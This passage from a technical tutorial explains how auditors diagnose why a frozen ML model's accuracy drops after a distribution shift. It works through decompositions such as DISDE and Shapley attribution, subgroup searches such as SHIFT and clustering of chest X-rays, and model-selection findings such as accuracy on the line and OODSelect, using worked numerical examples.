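2. Train the domain classifier. The samples contain 800 old and 400 new inputs of type *a*, so an *a* has a one-in-three chance of being new. They contain 200 old and 600 new inputs of type *b*, so a *b* has a three-in-four chance.
3. Weight the cases. The 800 old *a*s get a total weight of 267 and the 200 old *b*s a total of 150. The new sample gets the same totals, so *S* is 64 per cent *a* and 36 per cent *b*.
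4. Recalculate the error rates with these weights. The old sample gives 17.2 per cent and the new one 20.8.
5. Subtract along the chain from 14.0 to 17.2, 20.8 and 28.0. The three terms are 3.2 points for inputs, 3.6 for the relationship and 7.2 for inputs.

If the samples differ in size, let α be the new cases' share of the combined data. The weights for old and new cases become

$$w_P=\frac{\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)},\qquad w_Q=\frac{1-\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

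Each term suggests a different repair. When the step from old to shared inputs is large, the new data contain more of the hard cases that were already in the training data, and reweighting the old data may be enough. When the relationship term is large, the repair requires new labels or new input variables. When the step from shared to new inputs is large, the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before, and the repair requires collecting more of them.

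The two input terms are less distinct than these repairs make them seem. Type *b* made up a fifth of the old data, so it was hardly rare, yet the "rare or absent" term is the largest of the three. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, and advise treating them as similar in practice.

### Five answers from the same data

Each method calculates how much of the 14 points to attribute to the changed relationship by multiplying the ten points of extra error on *b* by a share of *b*. The methods differ only in which share they use.

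| Method | Share of *b* used | Relationship | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two terms, relationship first | 20% | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| DISDE with *s* ∝ min(*p*, *q*) | 33% | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| DISDE | 36% | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Average of the two orders | 40% | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Two terms, inputs first | 60% | 6.0 | 8.0 |

All five calculations are correct, so "concept shift raised the error rate by 3.6 points" means little unless the auditor states the definition. The two extreme rows correspond to questions someone might ask. Today's error rate would be 6 points lower if the relationship had stayed the same, and the error rate would have risen by 2 points if only the relationship had changed. The DISDE figure refers to a population that doesn't exist, which makes it harder to explain to a manager, but it relies only on inputs for which the auditor can measure both error rates.

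In this example the inputs account for more of the change under every definition, so the auditor can report the ranking. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions did not depend much on which shared distribution they chose. If the ranking changes with the definition, the auditor should report that instead of one set of figures.

### Recall for a single class

An auditor worried about fraud might run DISDE on the fraudulent messages alone. The relationship term would then be zero no matter what had changed between the two periods. All these messages have the same true label, and a frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, so *R<sub>P</sub>* and *R<sub>Q</sub>* can't differ on any input that occurs in both periods.

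The auditor can instead keep every message in the samples and use a loss that equals 1 for a missed fraud and 0 for everything else. The insurer's missed frauds rose from 15 to 32 per 1,000 messages, and DISDE can divide that rise of 17 between new kinds of message and familiar kinds that are now more often fraudulent. The same method works for any mistake the auditor can score case by case, but not for F1, which isn't an average over cases.

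### Employment in two states

Cai and colleagues used the model that loses nine points of accuracy between West Virginia and Maryland as a test case with a known cause. They withheld each person's level of education from the census records. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it, so two people with identical records were not equally likely to have a job in the two states. The researchers also created two age shifts by training one model only on people aged 25 or under and another on data with too many people in that age group, then testing both on the general population. The terms are in percentage points of lost accuracy.

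| Training data | Inputs, old to shared | Relationship | Inputs, shared to new | Repair | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, no education | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | add education | 61% to 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | add older people | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | reweight old data | 69% to 80% |

DISDE identified the right kind of shift each time. In the first row, the changed relationship accounts for three quarters of the loss, with a standard error of about one point. A modeller who saw this could ask what the records left out, think of education, and add it. Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, so they did not need to collect a training set in Maryland. Some of the nine-point gain may be unrelated to the shift, though, because a useful extra input tends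 to make a model more accurate everywhere. A real auditor would also have to guess which variable was missing.

The last row shows that the terms map only loosely onto repairs. Reweighting worked because the training data already contained some older people, although the largest term, 5.15 points, would ordinarily suggest surveying more of them. The researchers suspected this because the old-to-shared term was larger than in the row above, but an auditor could check more directly by counting the older people in the training data.

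### Satellite images

DISDE can also use a summary of the input instead of the input itself. Cai and colleagues took this approach to study models that classify land and building use from satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the new ones from 2016 or later, and the mix of world regions had also changed.

The researchers compared an ordinary network with one trained using DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), which uses unlabelled new images during training. DANN pushes the network towards internal features that look alike in both periods, so that what it learned from the old images might carry over. The DANN network did no better on the new images than the ordinary one. They applied DISDE to the features that feed each network's final layer.

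| Term | Ordinary network | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Features, old to shared | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Relationship between features and label | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Features, shared to new | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total loss of accuracy (points) | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN reduced the loss from shifted features from 7.4 points to 1.7, as intended. But the same features now went with different labels in the two periods, which caused a loss of 5.3 points. If schools made up 10 per cent of the old images and 30 per cent of the new ones, for example, DANN could match the overall feature distributions only by giving some new schools the same features as old images of something else.

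Both networks had the same images and labels, yet almost none of the ordinary network's loss counts as a changed relationship, while three quarters of the second network's does. Concept shift, in this sense, depends on how the input is described as well as on the world. Diagnosing the cause of a loss also doesn't guarantee that a method built for that cause will reduce it. The ordinary network's loss came almost entirely from shifted features, which DANN was built to address, but DANN didn't help.

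### Shapley attribution and the causal graph

Dividing the change into two or three terms is often too coarse. An auditor at a hospital may want to know whether the patients' ages, their blood tests or the link between blood tests and death changed. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the change among any number of "mechanisms", each of which is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. One mechanism could be the distribution of ages, and another the distribution of vital signs among patients of a given age.

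The order problem gets worse with more mechanisms, since three can change in six different orders. Zhang and colleagues average over all of them, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Let *v*(*C*) be the change in the model's average loss when only the mechanisms in the set *C* take their new form. With *n* mechanisms in the full set *N*, the share of mechanism *d* is

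$$\text{Attr}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{d\}}\binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1}\left[v(C\cup\{d\})-v(C)\right]$$

The shares add up to Δ, and a mechanism that did not change gets a share of zero. When the inputs and the relationship are the only two mechanisms, the formula averages the results from the two orders, as Kitagawa's method does, and gives 10 and 4 points in the earlier example.

To know which mechanisms exist, the auditor needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The direction of the arrows matters. For example, suppose 80 per cent of people with flu have a fever and 20 per cent of people without it do, and a model diagnoses flu in anyone with a fever. In winter the share of patients with flu rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The model is wrong for 20 per cent of patients with flu and 20 per cent of patients without it, so its overall error rate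 stays at 20 per cent.

If the graph runs from flu to fever, the only mechanism that changed is how common flu is, and its share of the change is zero, as expected. If an auditor draws the arrow from fever to flu instead, two mechanisms changed. Fevers became more common (38 per cent of patients instead of 26), and the share of fever patients who have flu rose from 31 per cent to 63. The Shapley calculation then attributes +5.6 points to the inputs and −5.6 to the relationship. Pure label shift appears as two large effects that happen to cancel. In a case where they didn't cancel, the insurer or hospital might try to repair a relationship that never changed. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument with a linear model and point out that one generally can't tell from data alone which way the arrows run.

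The researchers tested the method on intensive-care records. They trained a model to predict deaths at hospitals in the Midwest, after removing many of the older patients, and tested it on 250 patients in the South. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, got worse by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5 per cent, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data shrank the drop in performance by 36.6 per cent. This worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients or on both groups together. The two percentages may differ because the attribution describes the frozen model, while retraining produces a new one.

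In a second study, they trained models to find tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. Most of the performance loss between hospitals came from changes in the images, and little came from a changed relationship between images and labels. The researchers treated the image as the cause of the label because pathologists assign labels by looking at the images. They suggest DANN-style adversarial training as one possible remedy and note that earlier studies found such adaptation useful on these images. This type of repair therefore has some support here, but it failed on the satellite images, even though the diagnosis for the ordinary network was the same in both cases.

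Later work has extended the approach to models that outline structures in medical scans. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of estimating the loss if only the annotation protocol had changed and the scanner settings had not.

### Tracing the loss to single variables

Few auditors have a causal graph they would defend. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) offers a method that works without a full one. At the top level, the method changes the basic variables (such as age and sex) first, then the other inputs, and then the relationship. This is the inputs-first order, so it would attribute 6 points to the relationship in the example with *a* and *b*.

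At the second level, they estimate how well each variable explains the two later terms. They don't ask only whether a variable reproduces the average loss. Suppose the new relationship raised the error rate by 20 points for people on low incomes and left it unchanged for an equal number on high incomes. A hypothetical shift that involves only income gives rises of 18 and 2 points. A hypothetical shift that involves only marital status gives 10 and 10. Both have the right average, but the second misses who was affected. Feng and colleagues therefore score a variable by

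$$1-\frac{\text{average of (predicted change}-\text{actual change})^2}{\text{average of (actual change)}^2}$$

which gives 0.98 for income and 0.50 for marital status. They calculate such scores for many sets of variables, use Shapley values to divide the credit, and attach confidence intervals.

They applied the method to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70 per cent for patients in general and 53 per cent for those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the inputs. Comparing the variables' averages did not help, because nearly all of them had shifted significantly. The decomposition identified two diagnosis codes, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80 per cent of the hospital's heart failure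 patients reported current or past substance use. The intervals were too wide to show which of the two codes mattered more.

The accuracy of a second model, which predicts whether a person has public health insurance, fell from 84 per cent in Nebraska to 66 per cent in Louisiana. Here the changed relationship was the main cause, and income contributed most. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may differ between the states. Different rules on who qualifies for public insurance would produce the same pattern, and the decomposition can't distinguish the two explanations.

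To calculate the effect of one input's shift, the method still has to assume that the other inputs depend on that input as they did before. *ShapShift* (2026) describes a general trade-off in earlier methods, which either assume something about causes or the structure of the shift, or give only a coarse split. Some newer methods address narrower questions. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look only for a small set of variables behind a changed relationship, and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests subgroups separately for each kind of shift.

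### Inputs seen in only one period

No method can determine whether the relationship changed for an input that occurs in only one period. If type *c* first appears after the shift and the model gets half of those cases wrong, the model might always have failed on *c*, or it might have done well a year ago. DISDE attributes the whole loss on *c* to new inputs. This is a reasonable guide to repair, since the insurer has to label some *c* cases either way, but it doesn't show that the relationship was stable.

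Partial overlap makes the estimates unreliable. Suppose the domain classifier gives 980 of 1,000 old cases a 0.1 per cent chance of being new and the other 20 a 50 per cent chance. Those 20 cases then carry 91 per cent of the weight in the estimate of the old error rate on the shared distribution. The DISDE weights have an upper limit, but Zhang and colleagues weight old cases by *q*/*p*, so a case from a group that grew from 1 to 50 per cent of inputs gets a weight of 50. Their method also requires that every kind of new case could have occurred in the old data.

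In a supplement to the published version, Cai and colleagues recommend checking the domain classifier's probabilities before trusting the result. If the classifier separates old cases from new ones accurately and with high confidence, there may be no shared inputs to compare. Sometimes this happens because the auditor left in a variable that identifies the sample, such as a file name or a date. The average predicted probability that a case is new should also match the actual share of new cases. The auditor can split the data into parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that no case is scored by a classifier that has memorised it.

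### Unrecorded variables and broken inputs

The employment study shows how a missing variable can make a change in inputs look like concept shift. Suppose that in each of two states, 80 per cent of people with a degree and 50 per cent of those without one have jobs. If 20 per cent of people have a degree in the first state and 60 per cent in the second, then 56 per cent of people have jobs in the first and 68 per cent in the second. An auditor without data on degrees would see that people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states, which is concept shift by definition. If the records included degrees, the same difference would be covariate shift.

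A large relationship term therefore doesn't prove that anyone's behaviour changed. The auditor should first check whether the inputs omit something that affects the label, and then whether the labelling rules changed, because a rule change also increases this term. If nobody recorded the missing variable, background information may partly replace it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) proposes giving the model a description of each place along with individual records.

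A large input term is ambiguous too. If one of the insurer's input fields starts to arrive empty, every new message will differ from the old ones, and DISDE will report a large input term, which suggests collecting and labelling more of the new messages. Repairing the field would take less work and be more effective. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in the population from changes in how the data are produced. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes how to trace a shift back through the components of a software system, so that a parsing error goes to the team that runs the parser and only a lasting outside change leads to retraining.

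For images, the distinction is hard to draw even conceptually. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) points out that noise in a picture changes the input and also makes the picture's class less clear.

### Reading an attribution as a cause

The terms of a decomposition are differences between error rates, and some of those rates are for populations that never existed. "Income accounts for most of the relationship term" means that a hypothetical change involving income reproduces the pattern of extra errors. It doesn't mean that changing people's incomes, or removing income from the model, would restore the model's accuracy. Zhang's method comes closer to a causal claim, but only because the auditor supplies the causal graph. A wrong graph gives a different attribution, and the method doesn't detect the error.

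The decompositions also don't show how much of the loss retraining could remove. Employment is easy to predict for people under 18, who mostly don't work, and hard for those between 18 and 25, who may or may not be studying. A model can therefore do worse on the older group even when retraining wouldn't help. Cai and colleagues address this by decomposing regret, the gap between the model's loss and the loss of a model trained on the population in question. If both models do equally badly on an input, the regret is zero and the insurer should look for better input variables before it pays for more labels.

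The most direct test of a diagnosis is to make the suggested repair and measure the errors again, preferably on labelled cases not used in the diagnosis. Choosing among many repairs using one post-shift sample can create the adaptivity gap described earlier, though Cai and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in most reasonable uses.

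## Finding groups hit harder than their class

After the shift, the insurer's recall for routine messages rose from 90 to 92 per cent, so an auditor comparing classes would have no reason to look at them further. But suppose customers dictate about one in twenty routine messages to a phone. The split below is invented, but it adds up to the totals in the insurer's confusion matrices.

| Routine messages | Correct before | Correct after | Recall before | Recall after |
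|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 1,368 of 1,520 | 1,530 of 1,615 | 90% | 95% |
| Dictated | 72 of 80 | 34 of 85 | 90% | 40% |
| All | 1,440 of 1,600 | 1,564 of 1,700 | 90% | 92% |

Recall for dictated messages fell by 50 points inside a class that improved. This can happen because a class's recall is itself an average over subgroups, which are sets of cases that share an input feature or a recorded attribute. If *ω<sub>kg</sub>* is the share of class *k*'s cases that belong to subgroup *g*, and *r<sub>kg</sub>* is the model's recall on them, then

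$$r_k = \sum_g \omega_{kg}\, r_{kg}$$

Small subgroups have little effect on this sum. If the model had got every dictated message wrong and done as well as before on the typed ones, recall for the class would have fallen by only 4.5 points, which is within a five-point tolerance. A change in the subgroups' shares can also lower recall for the class even if the model does no worse on any subgroup. If recall stays at 95 per cent on typed messages and 60 per cent on dictated ones, but the dictated share grows from 5 to 25 per cent, recall for the class falls from 93 to 86 per cent.

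### Groups named in advance

The simplest approach is to list the subgroups before looking at any errors. The list should start with the groups the shift most likely affected, such as patients at the two Toronto hospitals that changed their blood test. It should also include people for whom a mistake would be especially harmful.

The auditor then calculates the change in recall for each subgroup in the same way as for a class. For dictated messages, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −62 to −38 points. With only about 80 messages in each sample, though, a drop from 90 to 80 per cent would have a margin of error of 11 points and could be due to chance. Each subgroup adds a test, so a long list makes each finding harder to establish.

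Recorded attributes may also not match what makes a case hard for the model. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, compared named groups with groups that an algorithm found. They trained a network to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. All the images came from one collection, so this was not a before-and-after audit, but the same problem arises within a single sample.

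The model detected 47 per cent of the enlarged hearts. Across 17 named groups, defined by attributes such as sex, age, race and the direction of the X-ray beam, this recall ranged from 39 to 60 per cent. Recall was highest for Black patients, but accuracy for them was 83 per cent, compared with 87 per cent overall, partly because the model raised more false alarms. Two of the specificities printed for named groups, 10 and 3 per cent, must be misprints, because accuracy has to lie between recall and specificity. An auditor would conclude from these results that the model is mediocre for everyone and somewhat worse for some.

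Many developers couldn't run this comparison. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4 per cent come with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19 per cent with information on age groups.

### Searching and testing on the same cases

A computer can search far more groups than anyone would list. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are 40 groups defined by one attribute, 760 defined by two and 9,120 defined by three. For images and text, which often lack recorded attributes, an algorithm can instead cluster cases that have similar representations in a neural network.

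A search through many groups will find one that looks bad even if the model does equally well on all of them. Suppose an auditor divides 4,000 cases into 200 groups of 20, and the model's true recall is 80 per cent in every group. The typical group will have 16 correct answers, but the worst will usually have only 10 or 11, a recall of 50 or 55 per cent. That low score is due to chance, so if the auditor collects 20 new cases of the same kind, their expected recall is still 80 per cent.

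The usual remedy is to search for groups in one part of the data and test them in the other. *SubROC* (2025), a search method for two-class models, does this by comparing each candidate group in the held-back part with 1,000 random sets of cases. The random sets match the group's size and class balance, because small groups have erratic scores and some scores depend on class balance. It then corrects for the number of candidates, which is much smaller than the number of groups in the original search.

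Splitting the cases in half, with one half used to find groups and the other to test them, makes the intervals in the test about 1.4 times as wide. Medical statisticians face the same choice when they look for patients who respond unusually well to a treatment. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) describes splitting as free of assumptions but liable to miss real effects. In simulations for *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025), methods that chose groups and estimated effects on the same data did poorly unless they pulled extreme estimates towards the average. Bayesian methods that did this gave the narrowest intervals without a split, but their results depend on how strongly the model pulls the estimates.

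An auditor who splits the data should keep each person's cases on the same side of the split. Otherwise the search may pick out a single customer with unusual spelling, and the test will confirm the finding on more of that customer's messages.

### Chest X-rays with 15 per cent recall

Bissoto and colleagues fitted their groups on one set of X-rays and measured performance on another. A separate network called CLIP, trained on ordinary images rather than medical ones, converted each X-ray to a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm used those numbers and the cardiomegaly model's predictions to sort the X-rays into 15 groups. The researchers then assigned each test image to a group and compared each group with all the other test images, correcting for multiple tests. Recall differed significantly in seven of the 15 groups.

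| Test images | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |
| Group A14 | 91% | 15% | 98% | 0.82 |
| Group A0 | 89% | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |
| Group A5 | 61% | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |

In group A14, accuracy was above average, but the model missed 85 of every 100 enlarged hearts. The published rates imply that only about 8 per cent of the group's images showed the condition, so labelling every image normal would have been about 92 per cent accurate.

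These recalls can mislead because the clustering used the model's predictions. If an auditor splits any set of X-rays into those that score above the threshold and those that score below it, recall will be 100 per cent in the upper set and zero in the lower one, however good the model is. Group A5 is close to such an upper set, since it consists mostly of images with high scores. The AUROC gives a partial check. In A14 it was only slightly below the overall figure, so the model ranked the group's images nearly as well as the rest but gave the enlarged hearts scores too low for the threshold. A lower threshold for this group would detect some of them but also cause more false alarms.

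It is unclear what the images in A14 have in common. Many show tubes or other support devices, but so do many in group A4, where recall was 39 per cent, with a margin of 18 points. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a network trained on biomedical images, they got different groups. Four of the 15 new groups were linked to lung diseases, while none of the original groups had been. The algorithm therefore finds only one of many ways to divide a dataset.

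The researchers argue that an unexplained group is still useful because the hospital can send its members to a specialist. They also tried to improve the model's results on one badly classified group, which contained many pacemakers, by retraining the model with more emphasis on that group. Macro-averaged recall on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0 to 73.2 per cent, but only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain could be due to chance.

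To apply the same method to a shift, an auditor could fit the groups once and assign both the pre-shift and post-shift samples to them with the same rule. Refitting after the shift would change which cases belong to A14. Leaving the model's predictions out of the clustering would also be safer, because a general fall in scores would move cases between groups and could hide the loss of recall.

### How SHIFT proposes and tests a group

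*Who experiences large model decay and why?*, by Singh, Xia and colleagues, presents SHIFT, a search designed for two samples. It looks for groups, defined by their inputs, in which the error rate rose by more than a tolerance δ. Before the search, the user sets δ and the smallest share of cases a group must have in both samples to count.

The researchers then divide each sample into two parts, usually halves. With the first part they train models that predict the error rate for an input *x* before the shift, *R<sub>P</sub>*(*x*), and after it, *R<sub>Q</sub>*(*x*). The candidate group contains every input for which the predicted increase exceeds the tolerance:

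$$A = \{x : \hat R_Q(x) - \hat R_P(x) > \delta\}$$

The hats mark estimates. The researchers use the second part to test whether the error rate in *A* rose by more than δ. Suppose 400 post-shift cases in the test half belong to *A* and the model gets 120 of them wrong, or 30 per cent. If the old error rate for such inputs was 18 per cent and the tolerance is five points, the increase exceeds the tolerance by seven points. The standard error is about 2.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The full test also corrects for errors in the estimated old rate. Because the test covers one proposed group rather than thousands, it needs no large correction for multiple comparisons.

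This version looks for groups in which the relationship between inputs and labels changed. A parallel version looks for groups in which the error rate rose because the inputs changed, but it can pick out misleading groups. Suppose half of all messages are hard, with a 40 per cent error rate, and half are easy, with a 10 per cent error rate. Customers used to send 80 per cent of each kind from an app and now send 20 per cent from it. The overall error rate stays at 25 per cent. Out of every 100 messages, the group that is hard *or* comes from the app used to contain 50 hard and 40 easy messages, with an error rate of 27 per cent. It now contains 50 hard and 10 easy ones, with an error rate of 35 per cent. The group's error rate rose only because of how its definition combines the two features. To avoid this, SHIFT removes features that are unrelated to the errors before it searches for changes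 in inputs.

If SHIFT finds a harmed group, it tests which variables could explain the loss. The test for age, for example, assumes that the new probability of a label depends only on age and the old probability. SHIFT then checks whether this assumption reproduces the extra errors in every large enough group to within the tolerance. If the data don't contradict the assumption, SHIFT reports age as a possible cause.

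A variable is therefore listed unless a test rejects it. With a small sample, few explanations can be rejected, so the list may include variables unrelated to the loss. This tendency appeared in the simulations, and the researchers accept it because they would rather investigate too many causes than miss the right one.

### Health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana

Singh and colleagues trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it to 12,000 people in Louisiana. They set the tolerance at five points and the minimum group size at 5 per cent. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, but by 19.4 points in a group that made up 50.6 per cent of the Louisiana cases. If the group was about as large in Nebraska, accuracy for everyone else fell by roughly eight points, less than half the group's loss.

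The harmed people tended to be unemployed or to have parents outside the labour force. SHIFT identified demographic variables, such as age, sex and marital status, as possible explanations. This doesn't quite agree with Feng and colleagues' analysis of a similar model for the same two states, in which income was the main explanation. The models and samples weren't identical, and failing to reject demographics as an explanation is weak evidence that they are the cause.

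The researchers then compared two repairs, both using 2,000 new cases from Louisiana. For the general repair, they retrained the model on all the variables and applied it to everyone. For the targeted repair, they fitted a correction from the original predictions and the demographic variables, and applied it only to the harmed group. The table gives the AUROC on 2,440 other Louisiana cases, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

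| Model | Everyone | Group harmed by the shift | Group harmed by general retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 (0.67–0.71) | 0.59 (0.55–0.62) | not reported |
| General retraining | 0.73 (0.71–0.75) | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) | 0.42 (0.25–0.59) |
| Targeted retraining | 0.75 (0.73–0.77) | 0.68 (0.64–0.70) | 0.66 (0.47–0.84) |

Both repairs clearly helped the group that the shift had harmed, and by about the same amount. The case for the targeted repair depends on the last column, where general retraining seems to have worsened predictions for a small group that the original model handled better. The targeted repair doesn't change predictions for people outside the harmed group. But the intervals in that column are very wide and overlap. The researchers also found this small group by searching for people for whom general retraining had made predictions worse, which biases the comparison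 in favour of the targeted repair. A fairer test would compare the two repairs on groups chosen without reference to either.

### Hospital readmissions

The second model predicts whether patients with heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days. Singh and colleagues trained it at an academic hospital and ran it at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but it fell by 15.4 points for a group that made up 41.8 per cent of the cases at the second hospital. If the group was about as large at the first hospital, its loss accounts for the entire average loss.

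SHIFT reported the number of emergency department visits as the leading explanation for both the part of the loss due to new inputs and the part due to a changed relationship. The researchers suspected that the variable meant different things at the two hospitals, and confirmed this by checking the code that extracted it from the records. After they corrected the extraction, the test for harm from changed inputs was no longer significant. This doesn't prove that the loss from that source disappeared, and a changed relationship may still account for some of the remaining errors.

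There was also a plausible explanation that involved no data error. The researchers point out that patients at safety-net hospitals go to the emergency department for different reasons than patients at academic hospitals. A team that accepted this explanation without investigating further might have collected new labels and retrained the model on a variable whose definition still differed between the hospitals.

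### What SHIFT can miss

In one simulation, the relationship changed only in a group with 7.8 per cent of the cases. Overall accuracy fell by half a point, which implies a fall of about six points within the group. SHIFT detected the change in 56 per cent of the simulated datasets, so a harmed group may well exist even when SHIFT finds none. Two older tests detected the change in 26 and 6 per cent. The paper gives the size of each sample as 8,000 cases in one place and 2,000 in another.

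A positive result shows that the error rate rose too much on average across the proposed group, but some kinds of case inside it may not have got worse. In that simulation, the proposed group matched the true one for about 74 per cent of cases. SHIFT also can't assess a group that appears only after the shift, because a group has to be large enough in both samples.

Singh and colleagues recommend choosing a minimum share that gives at least 100 cases. With a minimum of 5 per cent, that requires a sample of 2,000. Finding a group within a rare class requires far more. If fraud makes up 5 per cent of the insurer's messages and the group makes up 5 per cent of the fraud messages, getting 100 cases requires 40,000 randomly drawn messages. Singh and colleagues also counted all mistakes equally in their experiments, so a group in which the model misses a few more frauds but raises fewer false alarms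 could pass unnoticed. An auditor worried about fraud would need to use the missed-fraud loss described earlier.

### Accuracy on the line

An operator replacing a model that failed on a subgroup would naturally choose the candidate with the highest accuracy on existing test data. There is good evidence that this rule works on average. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models that do better on data like their training data also tend to do better after a shift. The pattern appeared in everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, across many architectures and training settings. Plotting each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old data gives points close to a rising line, as in the ImageNet replication described earlier.

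The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship for some artificially altered images and for a collection of tissue slides. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models that are more accurate on old data are less accurate on new data.

Subgroups can bend the line as well. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied shifts in which a minority grows from 10 to 50 per cent of the data. In one dataset, most cats were photographed indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the minority consisted of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A model can gain accuracy on the majority by paying more attention to the background, but this makes it worse on the minority. Two invented models show the effect:

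| Model | Majority | Minority | Old data (90:10) | New data (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 78% | 70% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |

Model B is eight points better on the old data, no better on the new data, and ten points worse for the minority. Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each dataset and found a nonlinear relationship between accuracy on the majority and accuracy on the minority. When the link between animal and background was strong, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority over part of the range.

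### Reversing the line with OODSelect

Liang's team knew which cases belonged to the minority, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for similar groups without that information. Their method, OODSelect, is named after "out-of-distribution", a common term for data that differ from the training data.

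They first train hundreds or thousands of models on the old data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out old cases. They then run every model on the new data and record which cases it gets right. Let *a* be the list of old accuracies and *b*(*s*) the list of the same models' accuracies on a selection *s* of *S* new cases. OODSelect looks for

$$\min_s\; \text{corr}(a,\, b(s)) \quad \text{with } S \text{ fixed}$$

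where corr is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. (The researchers put the accuracies on a stretched scale first, so that differences near 0 and 100 per cent count for more.) Trying every selection is impossible, so the program gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps, with a penalty if they don't add up to *S*. It uses 60 per cent of the models to choose the cases and 20 per cent to tune the search, and reports the correlation for the remaining 20 per cent.

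The most striking result came from 1,800 models that classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The old data came from four collections, and the new data were 71,433 images from a fifth. For comparison, the researchers also selected one set of images at random and another of the images that models most often misclassified.

| Images selected | Share of new data | OODSelect | Random | Most often wrong |
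|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Models that did better on the old data also did better on the new data as a whole, but they did worse on a selection of more than 70 per cent of the images. (For the 55,000 images, the paper gives −0.60 in one place and −0.46 in another, but both are negative.) The size of such selections varied widely between datasets. A reversal held for about half of the online comments but only 6 per cent of the sketches of objects.

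These correlations describe a ranking of many models, not how much any one model's error rate changed. A model could have 80 per cent accuracy on the old data and 84 per cent on the selected images, and still be part of a reversed ranking if models that were more accurate on the old data scored only 82 per cent on the selected images. An auditor of a single frozen model therefore learns nothing about Δ from OODSelect. The method is relevant when an operator has to choose between models.

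### Whether the selection creates the reversal

OODSelect searches for the cases that make the correlation as low as possible, so a low correlation on the models used in the search would prove little. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore computed the correlations in the table on models that played no part in the selection, so the selection has not simply fitted the quirks of particular models. The reversal weakened but persisted when they chose the images with one family of architectures and tested them with another. It also persisted when they compared only the models' ranks, which rules out a few extreme models as the cause.

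The controls used new models but the same images that the search had selected. Nobody has shown that the reversal carries over to new images of the same kind. Showing this would require a rule for deciding which images belong to the group, and the recorded attributes offer only a vague one. A label for miscellaneous conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68 per cent of the selected images and 61 per cent of the full set. With tens of thousands of images, that difference is statistically significant, but it is too small to separate the group from the rest.

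The size of the selection is also easy to misread, because adding images on which all the models score equally doesn't change the correlation. Suppose three models with old accuracies of 80, 85 and 90 per cent are tested on 100 new images. On the first 10, they get 7, 6 and 5 right, so the better models do worse. All three get the next 60 right, and on the last 30 they get 10, 15 and 20 right. Selecting the first 70 images gives scores of 67, 66 and 65, a perfect reversal, but it comes entirely from the first 10 images. A reversal on 70 per cent of the X-rays therefore doesn't mean that better models do worse on 70 per cent of patients.

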